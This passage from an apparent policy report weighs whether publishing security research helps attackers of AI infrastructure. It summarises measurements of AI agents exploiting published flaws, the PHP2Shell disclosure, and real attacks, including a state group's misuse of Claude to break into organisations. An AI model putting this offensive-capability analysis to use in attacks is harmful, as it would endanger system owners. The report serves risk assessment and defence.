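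On the LSE's business blog, Mitra and Ransbotham say attacks ended sooner after full disclosure because it also prompts owners to protect themselves sooner, and attackers then move on to other flaws. For this reason they don't conclude that limited disclosure is better. Their explanation is reasonable, but they infer the faster protection from the attackers' behaviour, and attackers might instead lose interest in a flaw because a newer one has appeared. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a Temple University seminar summary. People who find flaws also choose how to disclose them, so the flaws that went straight to the public may have differed from the rest.

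Bilge and Dumitras compared secret flaws with public ones and found an enormous rise in attacks after disclosure. Mitra and Ransbotham compared two routes to publication and found that the choice of route did not change the total number of attacks. These results are compatible, and together they suggest that publication brings in many more attackers whichever route the author takes, and that telling the vendor first mainly gives defenders more time before those attackers arrive.

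Some companies buy flaws from researchers and pass them to the vendor before any public notice. This might keep the information from attackers, or the information might leak. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2012) tested this with two years of security alerts. Flaws sold this way had a lower risk of exploitation and drew fewer attempts, and attacks on them spread less widely. A conference version (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey, 2008) also found fewer alerts and a longer wait before exploitation, but no reduction in the likelihood that attackers would exploit a flaw at all. The lower volume of attacks is the better-supported result because it appears in both versions. One author worked for SecureWorks, a company that sells security services.

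### Notice, details and working code

A publication can reveal that a flaw exists, explain how it works, or supply code that exploits it. Most of the studies don't separate these three kinds of disclosure, but there is some evidence about each.

A vendor's routine notice usually names the affected versions and the severity, but reveals fairly little about how to exploit the flaw. The best evidence on such notices comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which studied a surge in them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a group of large American firms early access to a model that is very good at finding flaws. Those firms more than doubled their disclosures relative to Chinese and Russian technology firms, which had no access. By June the American firms were disclosing more than four times as many flaws a month as in 2025.

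The share of the firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by 0.9 percentage points, from 1.4 percent before the launch. The number exploited did not change, though it should have risen with the number of notices if every notice attracted attackers. The share fell mainly because attackers were already using fewer of the flaws when the notice came out. This is encouraging, especially as Mitra and Ransbotham had found that full disclosure did more to speed up attacks in periods with many new flaws. But the notices in Mosk's study came largely from vendors that could fix the flaws themselves, so they are weak evidence of what happens when an outsider announces a flaw that has no patch. The study also covers only a few months, in which some attacks may have gone unnoticed.

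Publishing details seems to help attackers more than publishing a notice alone. In the honeypot study, the gap between 40 days with only a notice and 16 days with a patch suggests that a patch, which shows exactly what the vendor changed, may save attackers about three weeks. Some of that gap may instead reflect differences between flaws published with a patch and those published without one.

The effect of publishing working exploit code is the hardest to assess, though it is what people argue about most. Arora and colleagues included a variable for whether an exploit, or instructions for one, was available, and found no detectable effect. But because of how they built the model, that variable represents a single attacked flaw, so the result is very weak evidence. People also tend to write exploits for flaws that already attract attackers, which would make publishing code look harmful even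 if it had no effect.

Researchers can easily mistake the publication of exploit code for an attack. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that 40 percent of the exploitation dates in their first measurement came from a data source that had recorded the publication of exploits as exploitation. Most flaws never get public exploit code. In an earlier study by Householder and colleagues, which Bonhomme and Dulaunoy summarise, only 3,164 of 75,807 flaws had any. The median delay before that code appeared was 2 days, but the mean was 91 because a minority of exploits appeared very late.

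Defenders use exploit code too. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (2026) describes a tool that turns published exploits into rules for spotting attacks in a computer's logs. Of the 45 flaws used to test it, 37 already had a published detection rule. For 33 of those 37, exploit code had been public for a median of 22 days before the first rule appeared. Releasing exploit code without a detection rule may therefore give attackers a head start of about three weeks, which an author could avoid by publishing both together.

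### Current times to exploitation and repair

Recent figures for how quickly attackers exploit a flaw range from days to most of a year. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reported that the average "time to exploit" fell from 32 days to five in 2023 (Breaker Rolfe, 2024, *Google Mandiant*). The median delay was 298 days among the flaws in Bonhomme and Dulaunoy's data with recorded exploitation after the notice.

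Most of that difference probably comes from how each group dates the first attack. Mandiant investigates break-ins, and classed 97 of the 138 exploited flaws it tracked for 2023 as zero-days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy rely mostly on the dates when catalogues listed flaws as exploited. A catalogue can list a flaw only after someone has noticed an attack, sometimes years after the attack began. In their data, exploitation comes before the notice for only about 3 percent of the flaws whose order is clear. An official report by the Five Eyes intelligence allies, quoted in Schneier on Security's *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days* (2024), is closer to Mandiant's result, finding that attackers first exploited most of 2023's most frequently exploited flaws as zero-days.

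The catalogue dates still give an upper limit on the time between notice and exploitation. A quarter of the 2,389 flaws with a clear delay had recorded exploitation within 28 days of the notice, so the true share exploited that quickly is probably higher. Attackers exploited all of these flaws, but most published flaws are never exploited.

Public exploit code now tends to appear quickly for the most important flaws. *Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* reports a median of 12 days from disclosure to public code for severe flaws in the American government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, counting only those for which such code existed. Vendors work on a similar timescale, with Bonhomme and Dulaunoy finding a median gap of 13 days for exploited flaws whose first recorded patch came after the notice. Mosk cites research in which zero-days stayed unpatched for a median of 9 days and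 a mean of 34 after someone detected the attack.

Owners can take far longer to install fixes than vendors take to release them. *Upgraded Software and Embedded Improvements* (2024) tracked the server software of more than 150,000 medium and large American organisations between 2000 and 2018. It found that 57 percent used software with severe flaws when secure versions were available. Not all firms updated in response to news of a severe flaw, and the cost of the update affected how they responded. Automatic updates may have sped up installation since then, but the recent studies can't confirm it. Mosk observes when vendors released fixes, not when anyone installed them. The Five Eyes agencies say that attackers have the most success with a flaw in the two years after its disclosure, which would be surprising if nearly everyone patched within weeks.

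The case for publishing is weaker when fixes are installed slowly. In the earlier invented example of a flaw in serving software, publication reduced the risk because it raised the chance of a timely fix to 0.9. If that chance is only 0.5 and the other numbers are unchanged, publication no longer reduces the risk. A company with a good security team can probably do better than 0.5, but many owners in the server study might not have done so.

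### From software to the other layers

The results apply most directly to AI serving software, which is ordinary software with vendors, patches and public notices. Publicity probably makes its vendors release patches sooner, and attackers probably learn about a flaw from its patch. This second effect is a particular concern where projects copy each other's code, as with the flaw that Oligo found, because an attacker who understands the patch can look for unpatched copies. A large AI company that runs its own serving software can install a patch everywhere as soon as it decides to. Smaller firms that download the same software are more likely to behave like the organisations in the server study.

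The older estimates of how quickly attackers exploited published flaws are less reliable than the findings on whether publication increased or decreased attacks, because most of the data come from before AI models could write exploits. The studies of attackers also mainly record attacks on whatever vulnerable computers they can reach. A foreign intelligence service that wants one company's model weights would barely appear in such data, but a single success could matter more than millions of failed attempts elsewhere.

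The software results should roughly hold for chip flaws that a firmware update can fix, although operators may hesitate to interrupt expensive machines to install the update. Publicity about a flaw in a chip's design might get the vendor to start on a replacement sooner, but it would probably do little more.

Mitra and Ransbotham found that attacks on software ended sooner under full disclosure, which they attribute to owners protecting themselves sooner. An owner who needs five years to change a site's buildings, power or cooling can't do that, so publication could make attacks start earlier without making them end earlier. The increase in attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found doesn't apply to physical sites either, because copying a software exploit takes almost no effort, whereas every attack on a building needs people, equipment and someone willing to risk arrest. An estimate for a physical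 weakness therefore shouldn't use the 29 days that vendors saved or the factor of 100,000.

Slow installation isn't a problem when the developer hosts the model. But a new filter may stop the published method and miss a close variant, and then the flaw can't be classed as patched or unpatched, as these studies require. Attacks are also harder to count, because a public model, unlike a honeypot, receives requests from millions of ordinary users, and the developer has to guess which requests are attacks.

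## How AI models change what a published description is worth

Most of the attacks in those software studies date from a time when only a skilled person could turn a published description into working code. AI models can now do part of that work, so a published description is more useful to readers who lack that skill. But attackers can also use models to find weaknesses that nobody has published, so withholding a description protects less than it did.

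In the earlier invented example, the better-equipped group gained sixteen times as much from a report as the small group, only because it was better at filling in missing knowledge. An AI model that gave the small group the same ability would close that gap and extend the Goldilocks zone to less skilled readers.

The loss of secrecy raises q, the chance that the attacker already knows of the weakness. Take the invented flaw in serving software again, with owners so slow to install patches that publishing and silence both carry a risk of 0.40. Suppose AI raises u, the chance that publication gives an attacker usable knowledge, from 0.6 to 0.9. The risk of publishing rises to 0.475 while the risk of silence stays at 0.40, so the author should stay silent. If AI also raises q from 0.5 to 0.8, the risk is 0.49 with publication and 0.64 without, so the author should publish. With u at 0.9, publishing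 becomes the safer choice once q passes 0.6. The right choice therefore depends on whether AI has done more to help attackers use published descriptions or to help them find weaknesses without them.

### Attacks with and without a description

Researchers can measure both p₁ and p₀ directly by running the same AI agent with a text and without it. They can't do this with a human attacker, because they can't remove a report from a person's memory. Fang and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, tested an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4 this way on 15 publicly known flaws in real software. The agent exploited 13 flaws (87 percent) when it had the public description and one (7 percent) when it didn't. GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanning tools exploited none, according to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based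 AI Agents* (2026).

An uplift of 80 percentage points from a routine public notice is very large, but the sample of 15 flaws was small. Fang and colleagues could also use only flaws they could reproduce, which may have favoured the easier ones. *CVE-Bench* (2025) made the same comparison on 40 web applications with a later model, GPT-4o. Agents exploited up to 25 percent of the flaws with a description and up to 13 percent without, an uplift of about 12 points. The two tests used different flaws and different agents, so the lower figure doesn't show a trend, but it is a good reason not to quote 80 points as typical.

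Most later tests give the model a description or a patch in every run, so they measure how far it can get with published material but not how far it would have got without it. *FORGE* (2026) describes a system that took 603 catalogued flaws, generated a test application for each and then attacked it. The system got 424 applications running and triggered the flaw in 409 of them. It went on to exploit the flaw in 328, and took full control in only 33. The average cost was $1.50 per flaw, or about $900 for the whole set.

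Most of the failures came from building the test applications, a step that an attacker with a real target could often skip. A live system, though, probably has defences that a freshly generated application lacks. At these prices, a reader can also afford to check whether a published attack is feasible, which used to require expertise or someone else's assurance.

Patches are another kind of published description, and attackers in the honeypot study seemed to learn from them. *CyberBinGym* (November 2026) gave three agents compiled, patched software without the source code. The agents identified the underlying flaw in most tasks, but their success rates for turning it into a working exploit were 64 to 79 percentage points lower. Agents can therefore already do much of the work of understanding a patch, though the rest of the attack remains hard for them.

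### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind Project Glasswing, provides evidence on both effects. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, summarises Anthropic's announcement of 7 April 2026 that the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Nobody had published those flaws, so keeping them secret would not have stopped an attacker with the same model.

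Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. According to Quinn's news report on the tests, AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and treated exploiting flaws separately from finding them. For exploitation, the research group combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

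Part of that jump came from a benchmark of 898 real flaws, each supplied with a description. *ExploitGym* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, concluded that agents "already exploit a non-trivial fraction of real-world vulnerabilities", including some in the core of an operating system. Each agent had one attempt with limited time and money, so a patient attacker might do better. But Epoch AI notes that the test ran with standard protections switched off, which made the task easier than a real attack.

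The evidence on finding flaws is less clear, because no suitable benchmark still had room for improvement. Epoch AI looked instead at serious flaws reported by 21 organisations, which exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142 percent in April and 262 percent in May. The increase could reflect a leap in ability or greater spending. Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and earlier models might have found just as many flaws for the same money.

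Two smaller pieces of evidence suggest that they might have. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited software library, had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no sign that it outperformed the earlier tools. The startup AISLE says that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased. But recognising a flaw is probably easier than finding it in a whole program. If so, a publication that only indicates which part of a program to examine may give a weak model most of the help it needs to find a flaw.

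Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws is mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and judges severity better. On this evidence, the model clearly raised u. It is harder to say how much the model raised q, partly because earlier models may already have done so.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs on the servers of about 70 percent of websites. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that in 2024 researchers found several worrying bugs in it, which went unfixed because nobody could exploit them. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) also reports that a small team of maintainers knew of the problem long before the public did.

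In August 2026 the security firm Calif found a critical flaw with help from an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, during an audit that OpenAI funded. Wiz, Google's security company, says it independently found the same flaw and a related one some weeks later, also with AI (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The two flaws could let an outsider take over a server without logging in. Calif used only generally available models, and it thought knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

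The researchers told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language. Over the following months, they worked together to get fixes to the biggest web hosts before releasing them to everyone on 21 October.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure* (Poireault, 2026) reports that a honeypot run by Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October. Three days later a forum user posted the flaws' catalogue numbers, the affected versions and the kind of damage they could cause. *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the post gave the wrong release date and overstated the severity score. European and British authorities told organisations to prepare for immediate patching. French public bodies, the Dutch national cyber security centre and the University of Vienna took websites offline.

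Early on 21 October, about 12 hours before the patches came out, Amazon saw more attempts, apparently from several attackers. Further exploits appeared within hours of the patches' release. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, counted thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours of it, and later millions.

Few of these attempts seem to have worked. By 26 October a research laboratory in Delft had logged more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher had recorded 35 successful attacks on decoy servers that he had configured so that attacks would probably succeed. There was still no known mass exploitation. One security company withdrew its statement that attackers had used the flaws against a European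 government agency.

Confirmed attacks on real targets had begun to emerge by the end of the month. On 29 October Greig (2026), in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*, reported that one security firm had seen at least six successful exploitations. Another firm described a suspected Chinese campaign against servers affiliated with the US government. The attacker had to combine the PHP flaws with another flaw to gain full control. The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell Attack Roots 25 Servers, Breaches U.S. Government-Affiliated Network* (2026) puts the number of servers at 25 and calls the exploit AI-assisted. Arghire (2026), in *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path*, reported that a related flaw reopened the same route in November. By 3 December Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, was asking whether the industry had overreacted.

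The case is fairly good evidence that a software flaw is now unlikely to stay secret for long. Two teams found the flaws within weeks of each other, after the flaws had been in the code for more than a decade. Whoever attacked Amazon's honeypot on 17 October may also have found them independently, or may have stolen the details from someone in the disclosure process. But both teams had used the same OpenAI model. They were also experts, so their success doesn't mean that an amateur could have found the flaws.

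The first attempt came before the forum post, so the post can't have caused it. The post contained no method, but other attackers may have learned from it that a search of PHP would find a flaw. The attempts before the patches are consistent with that, with a leak of technical details, or with independent discovery. After the release, exploits appeared within hours, compared with an average of 16 days for flaws published with a patch in the honeypot study of 2002 and 2003. AI is an obvious explanation for some of that difference, and so is the extraordinary attention on PHP that week, since the older study sampled flaws at random.

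The lack of mass exploitation also does not prove that attackers with AI are weaker than people feared. The big hosts had patches early, many owners took sites offline, and the flaws were hard to exploit reliably. Whittaker credits coordinated disclosure but also thinks "we got lucky". The security firm Trail of Bits had built an exploit that reportedly worked against standard production servers, but kept it private. Nobody can say how the month would have gone if that code had been public.

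The bugs from 2024 are perhaps the most instructive part for authors and owners, because people had known about them and reasonably set them aside until a team with better tools made them exploitable. Published weaknesses in AI serving software could become dangerous in the same way, years after their authors judged them harmless. An estimate of u made at publication may therefore be much too low for readers two years later.

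### Faster testing and slower repair

AI models can also help defenders use published descriptions, for example in adversary emulation, a form of red-teaming that reproduces a known attacker's methods. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* describes work with Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. The laboratory's researchers gave Claude a set of ready-made tools and asked it in ordinary language to emulate attacks. They estimate that reconstructing an attack took three hours instead of several weeks.

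The time saved is useful mainly because engineers can change a defence and rerun the attack the same day. The three-hour figure is the laboratory's own estimate and doesn't come from a side-by-side comparison with human experts. The experiment dates from summer 2025 and used Claude Sonnet 4, so a current model would probably do better. Data centres also depend on control systems for power and cooling, so this experiment is more relevant to the lowest layer of AI infrastructure than the web application tests are. Attackers could save time in the same way, but they would usually have a less accurate copy of the plant to practise on than its owner has.

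Researchers have measured defensive gains much less than offensive ones. Only one benchmark in Epoch AI's index is explicitly about defence, and it asks a model to write rules for detecting attackers based on reports about them. Some practical results are still impressive. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said the latest models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) notes that researchers in a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, built systems that both find flaws and patch them.

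Maintainers and owners may not be able to keep up. Whittaker reports that the PHP Foundation told Reuters bug reports were rising while its number of contributors stayed about the same. To ease this problem, the programme that paid for the PHP audit has security engineers check AI findings before passing them to maintainers, and help write the patches and tests, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Even then, a patch reaches only some owners. The PHP fixes covered version 8.2 and later, so anyone running an older version had to upgrade first.

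AI therefore probably raises f₁, the chance of a timely fix after publication, much more for a large company that writes and installs its own fixes than for a volunteer project with nobody free to deal with a finding.

### Published text as training data

A publication can also help an attacker who never reads it. Developers train models on large amounts of text, much of it from the web, so a report posted online may become training data. The model can then give users information from the report. A model probably retains little from one obscure paper, but it is more likely to retain a claim that many other sites repeat. Taking the report down later does not change models already trained on it.

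This complicates the experiments that compare results with and without descriptions. A model tested on an old flaw may have been trained on the flaw's description, even if the researchers leave that description out of the test. The measured p₀ would then be too high, and the measured uplift from publication too low.

Developers can try to remove hazardous text before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) filtered out text about biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and did no worse on unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning it during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (pieces of words) of text about biological threats. This resistance matters for models with downloadable weights, because users can retrain them.

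But the filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool. This limit is serious for descriptions of attacks. The agent in the experiment by Fang and colleagues was given the description, so filtering its training data would probably have made little difference to its 87 percent success rate. Filtering does more against a user who doesn't know what to ask for than against one who already has the report or whose model can find it online.

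Filtering training data may also work less well outside biology. O'Brien and colleagues used models far smaller than the leading ones, and they could remove a fairly distinct body of text without harming other abilities. In computer security, attackers and defenders learn from the same notices, patches and textbooks. Filtering out descriptions of software flaws would probably also make a model worse at fixing them.

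## What attackers of AI infrastructure have drawn on

Recorded attacks are a better guide to what attackers use than tests of AI agents, which measure how much a published description could help an attacker. So far, attackers of AI infrastructure have mostly used ready-made tools and simple methods such as arson, against targets that anyone could locate. No public account traces any of these attacks to a think tank's report, though published security research does feature in some of the cyber cases. The nearest physical comparison is with plots against the American power grid, whose plotters read a fair amount, though little of it was security research.

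The questions for every case are who attacked, what they used, whether any of it came from published security or strategic work, and whether they could have carried out the attack without that work. Answering the last question always requires judgement.

### Attacks on AI software

The clearest case of attackers using a published weakness involves Ray, open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines. In 2023 researchers reported that anyone who could reach a Ray cluster over a network could run code on it without logging in. Ray's developer, Anyscale, disputed that this was a flaw because it had designed Ray for use inside a trusted network. But many users had connected their clusters to the open internet. In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had been taking over these exposed clusters for months to mine cryptocurrency and steal credentials. In November 2025 Oligo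 reported a second campaign, which spread from cluster to cluster by itself.

The attackers in the first Ray campaign may not have needed researchers' work to find the flaw. Oligo dated the campaign to September 2023, about two months before the flaw was listed in the public vulnerability catalogue, and Ray's developers advised users in the documentation to keep clusters off open networks. The flaw was widely known by the time of the second campaign, so publicity may well have attracted those attackers.

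Publicity helped defenders much less. Because Anyscale rejected the complaint, there was no patch at first, and many automated scanners didn't warn users. Oligo estimated that a few thousand Ray servers were exposed at the time of its first report and more than 230,000 by the second. In the earlier inequality, publication may have raised u while barely raising f₁.

Criminals have also taken an interest in red-team tools. HexStrike AI, which its developer released for security testing in 2025, connects an AI model to more than 150 existing security programs. The security company Check Point found people on criminal forums discussing how to use it against newly announced flaws in networking equipment, and some claimed to have succeeded. Those claims are poor evidence that an attack succeeded, and the equipment wasn't AI infrastructure.

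Anthropic's November 2025 report of an espionage campaign is better evidence about attackers' use of published tools. The company judged that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few. Claude did most of the work, and the group relied overwhelmingly on existing open-source security testing tools. A state group could have built or bought its own tools, so the published ones probably saved it time and money without giving it a new ability. The campaign was also more a misuse of AI infrastructure than an attack on it. CSIS, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, expects terrorist organisations to rely mostly on commercial models and open-source tools as well.

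Some attackers have targeted the AI industry's suppliers. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #71*, a newsletter from spring 2026, describes a wave of attacks in which hackers planted backdoors on developers' computers and stole private data from Mercor, which supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic. Google's threat researchers attributed one of the largest attacks to hackers linked to North Korea. The newsletter mentions no published research behind the attacks. The hackers probably didn't need any for the basic idea, since attacking a target through its suppliers was well known long before 2026.

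### Strikes on data centres in wartime

Iran's attack of 1 March 2026 directly hit two data centres, although most accounts say three. Amazon said in a statement, quoted in CRN's *Drone Strikes Hit AWS Data Centers 'Due To' Middle East Conflict*, that drones struck two facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that another drone landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. DataCenterNews reports that the attack disrupted services, including banking, payments and ride-hailing, for more than 24 hours.

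Some later incidents are less certain. Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers and What That Does* cites a *Financial Times* report of another strike on an Amazon data centre in Bahrain on 1 April. Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data centre in Dubai the next day, but local authorities denied it, according to DataCenterNews. On 11 March a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also struck a state-run bank's data centre in Tehran.

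The attackers would not have needed anyone's report to find the buildings. Data centres have addresses, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, and states have their own surveillance. In April an Iranian general published a video that threatened an AI campus in Abu Dhabi and showed satellite images of it. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the caption read "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google". If Google's maps did obscure the site, a state with another source of images could still see it.

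In *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, the British defence think tank RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran targeted the Emirati sites deliberately, but highly unlikely that it knew whether the American or Israeli military used them. Cloud companies don't publish lists of their customers or say where they keep each one's data. A report matching military customers to buildings would have given Iran valuable target-specific information, but Iran probably attacked without it. RUSI suggests several motives, and two would apply whatever the buildings held: damaging the Gulf states' reputation as a safe place to invest, and disrupting ordinary people's lives.

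Published analysis might still have suggested the target. RUSI's researchers had already written about armies that run battlefield software on commercial clouds, and Iran's Revolutionary Guard justified the strikes by claiming that the data centres supported enemy forces. But the Guard could have got that idea from the US military's publicly known $9 billion cloud contract with Amazon and other companies. According to Georgia Tech's article, Iran may have hit the data centres simply because they were easy targets. It launched thousands of missiles and drones at the Emirates and Bahrain, and data centres are large, fragile and without air defences of their own. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, thinks instead that the attackers wanted to create doubt about the Emirates' AI plans. That wouldn't have required technical research either, since the plans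 were well known.

Amazon's own statement may have been the publication most useful to Iran. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) reports that within two days Amazon confirmed how many sites had been hit in each country, and that the strikes had damaged buildings and disrupted their power. The Revolutionary Guard said it had attacked partly to learn what role the facilities played in supporting enemy forces, so any account of the damage was useful to it. But Amazon could hardly have kept quiet, because it was advising customers to move their work to other regions. The statement probably helped those customers more than it helped Iran, which would have learned about the banking outages from the news anyway.

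On 30 November 2026 Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, threatened to attack more data centres if the United States resumed its strikes on Iran. He predicted the "greatest economic crisis of the century" (Cook, 2026, *Iran threatens US-owned data centers*). *Iran threatens to target US data centers in Middle East* (Hürriyet Daily News) reports that he meant facilities still under construction and expected a crisis worse than that of 1929. Stephen (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, notes that Rezaei gave no evidence that Iran could do so much damage, and that the American AI industry doesn't depend only on sites in the Middle East.

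Rezaei's threat relies on the importance of AI investment to the American economy, which Western commentators often discuss. They may have suggested the target to him, much as American officials' warnings suggested biological weapons to al-Zawahiri, but there is no message like al-Zawahiri's to confirm it. By November, Iran could also draw on the results of its own strikes.

### Violence by opponents of AI

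Most opposition to data centres is lawful. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) cites a count of hundreds of local opposition groups across 42 American states by the end of 2025. Their members' complaints include water pollution, electricity bills and noise. Some official monitoring doesn't distinguish these people from violent opponents. Sledge and Biddle (2026), in *Philly Cops Admit That They’re Tracking “First Amendment Activity” Critical of AI*, report that police search social media for posts opposing AI data centres. Any threat figures compiled this way would include a lot of lawful political activity.

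The known attacks on infrastructure are few and crude. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) describes an anarchist cell that set fire to the construction site of an AI campus near Paris in November 2025. In January 2026 the Vulkangruppe, an anarchist network that has carried out at least 13 attacks since 2011, damaged power cables in Berlin. The attack cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses, and the group gave AI data centres' demand for electricity as one of its reasons. The American Security Project also reported homemade explosives outside data centres, but it is harder to say who was responsible for them.

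The Soufan Center (2025) describes an even simpler case in Kathmandu, Nepal, where demonstrators burned a data centre and disrupted internet access nationwide. It wasn't an AI data centre, and the demonstrators were angry about corruption and unemployment, among other things.

Other attackers targeted people. On 6 April 2026 someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre, and left a note opposing data centres. Four days later a man allegedly threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. *Beyond Misuse* (Veilleux-Lepage, 2026) says the suspect was reportedly carrying a list of the names and home addresses of AI executives and investors. Veilleux-Lepage stresses that no court had yet established these allegations, and that scepticism about AI isn't a sign of extremism. The suspect had once joined a group that wants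 to pause AI development, and the group distanced itself from the attack.

None of these attacks required insight into how AI infrastructure works. As Lubrano describes them, the anarchists' statements are about war, surveillance and the environment, and contain nothing that looks like security research. The publications that influenced this violence were mostly by extremists. Lubrano's *A Silent Escalation* (2026) traces part of the interest in critical infrastructure to Theodore Kaczynski, the American bomber who wrote that opponents of technology should attack what the system most depends on. That idea has influenced readers for decades.

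Lubrano also reports that after anarchist blogs circulated a call to attack Tesla in spring 2025, attackers struck dealerships in several European cities, including Toulouse, Rome and Berlin. Some of these attacks would probably have happened anyway, because anarchists had already attacked Tesla in 2023 and 2024, and there were large protests against its chief executive, Elon Musk, at the time. Still, the call probably contributed appreciably to the attacks.

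News reports can have a similar effect. The suspect in the Altman case reportedly took inspiration from the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive in 2024. This is a template hazard created by coverage of a crime.

Online threats show that the idea of sabotaging data centres is already widespread. The Soufan Center finds that physical sabotage of data centres is the most common threat in the anti-AI material it monitors, although only a small but growing number of comments are violent. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026) distinguishes people whose main aim is to destroy technology from other extremists who borrow the theme. A report saying that data centres could be sabotaged would do almost nothing to give either group the idea, but it could still help them choose a target or fill in missing knowledge.

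The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* advises analysts to look for a specific target, reconnaissance, capability and movement towards action, because hostile comments alone don't amount to planning. Most people who post threats never take those steps. The article also warns that attackers may turn to less protected parts of the network that data centres depend on, and names several. Owners of those parts ought to know this, but an extremist reading the article would learn it too.

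### What power-grid plotters had read

American prosecutors have charged several groups of neo-Nazis and other white supremacists with planning attacks on electrical substations. Investigators can seize phones and chat logs in such cases, so there is some evidence of what the plotters read and shared.

In 2022 three men pleaded guilty in Ohio to conspiring to attack substations in different parts of the United States. According to the Justice Department, one of them raised the idea with another after they met in an online chat group, and they recruited others using a reading list of books that promoted white supremacy and neo-Nazism. Going by that account, the reading supplied a motive rather than instructions for carrying out an attack.

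The Baltimore case is more relevant to concerns about publishing attack concepts. In 2025 a jury convicted Brandon Russell, the founder of a neo-Nazi group, of conspiring to attack substations around the city. Prosecutors said he had posted links to public maps of infrastructure and explained that a few attacks could cause failures to spread through the grid. American newspapers had reported a federal analysis with a similar conclusion in 2014, and extremists have repeated the idea since. Russell could have learned it from the newspapers or from other extremists. If the idea started with the federal analysis, later readers may have encountered it without seeing the original, so counting a report's downloads could badly understate its influence.

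Other plotters studied earlier crimes. Prosecutors said that members of a group that included Marines had researched and discussed at length a substation attack whose perpetrators were never identified. A man arrested in Nashville in 2024 had also studied earlier attacks and concluded from them that he needed a different method.

Most of these plotters could probably have found a substation without a map. The Nashville suspect's change of plan is better evidence of uplift, because he appears to have learned something about feasibility that he would have struggled to learn otherwise. But police stopped all these plots before an attack, so no one can say whether the reading would have made one succeed. Informants were involved in both the Baltimore and Nashville cases. Plotters who discuss their sources with strangers are easier to catch and may not be typical.

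### How often a publication mattered

The table applies the four questions to the main cases. It leaves out the attacks on individuals, which didn't target infrastructure, and HexStrike AI, because the forum posts don't establish that an attack took place.

| Case | Attacker | What they used | Known role of published work | Could they have done without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray clusters, 2023–2025 | Criminals | A disputed flaw in exposed clusters | Public reports of the flaw, at least by the second campaign | Probably |
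| Espionage using Claude, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | An AI model and open-source tools | Published testing tools | Yes, at greater cost |
| AI software suppliers, 2026 | Criminals and hackers linked to North Korea | Backdoors and theft of data | None known | Unclear |
| Gulf data centres, 2026 | Iran | Drones | None known | Almost certainly |
| AI campus near Paris, 2025 | Anarchist cell | Arson | None known | Almost certainly |
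| Berlin power cables, 2026 | Anarchist network | Arson | None known | Almost certainly |
| American grid plots | Neo-Nazis and other white supremacists | Public maps and accounts of earlier attacks | Extremist writing and news, possibly a federal analysis | Less clear |

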